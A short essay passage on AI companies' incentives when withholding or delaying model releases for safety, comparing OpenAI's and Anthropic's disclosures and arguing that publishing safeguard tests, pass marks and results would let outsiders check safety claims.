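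Calling a model too dangerous to sell can also advertise its power. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* recalls that OpenAI at first released only a weaker version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared the model would flood the world with misinformation. The article says this fear turned out to be exaggerated, but it found Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos more credible. A company that keeps a model for its own engineers, as Anthropic did with Model 2, gives up sales but keeps much of the benefit.

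These two sets of rewards don't cancel out. A company could announce a delay to win credit for caution, then approve the release a few weeks later because it needs the revenue. It could also describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety measure. Outsiders can check for both if the developer publishes the test that the old safeguards failed, the pass mark, and the new safeguards' result. OpenAI came closer to this than Anthropic did. For Astra, OpenAI published refusal rates for the old and new models, while Anthropic said that its classifiers were below its own standard. But OpenAI gave no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether the new model's 91.5 percent, up from 59 percent, is high enough.
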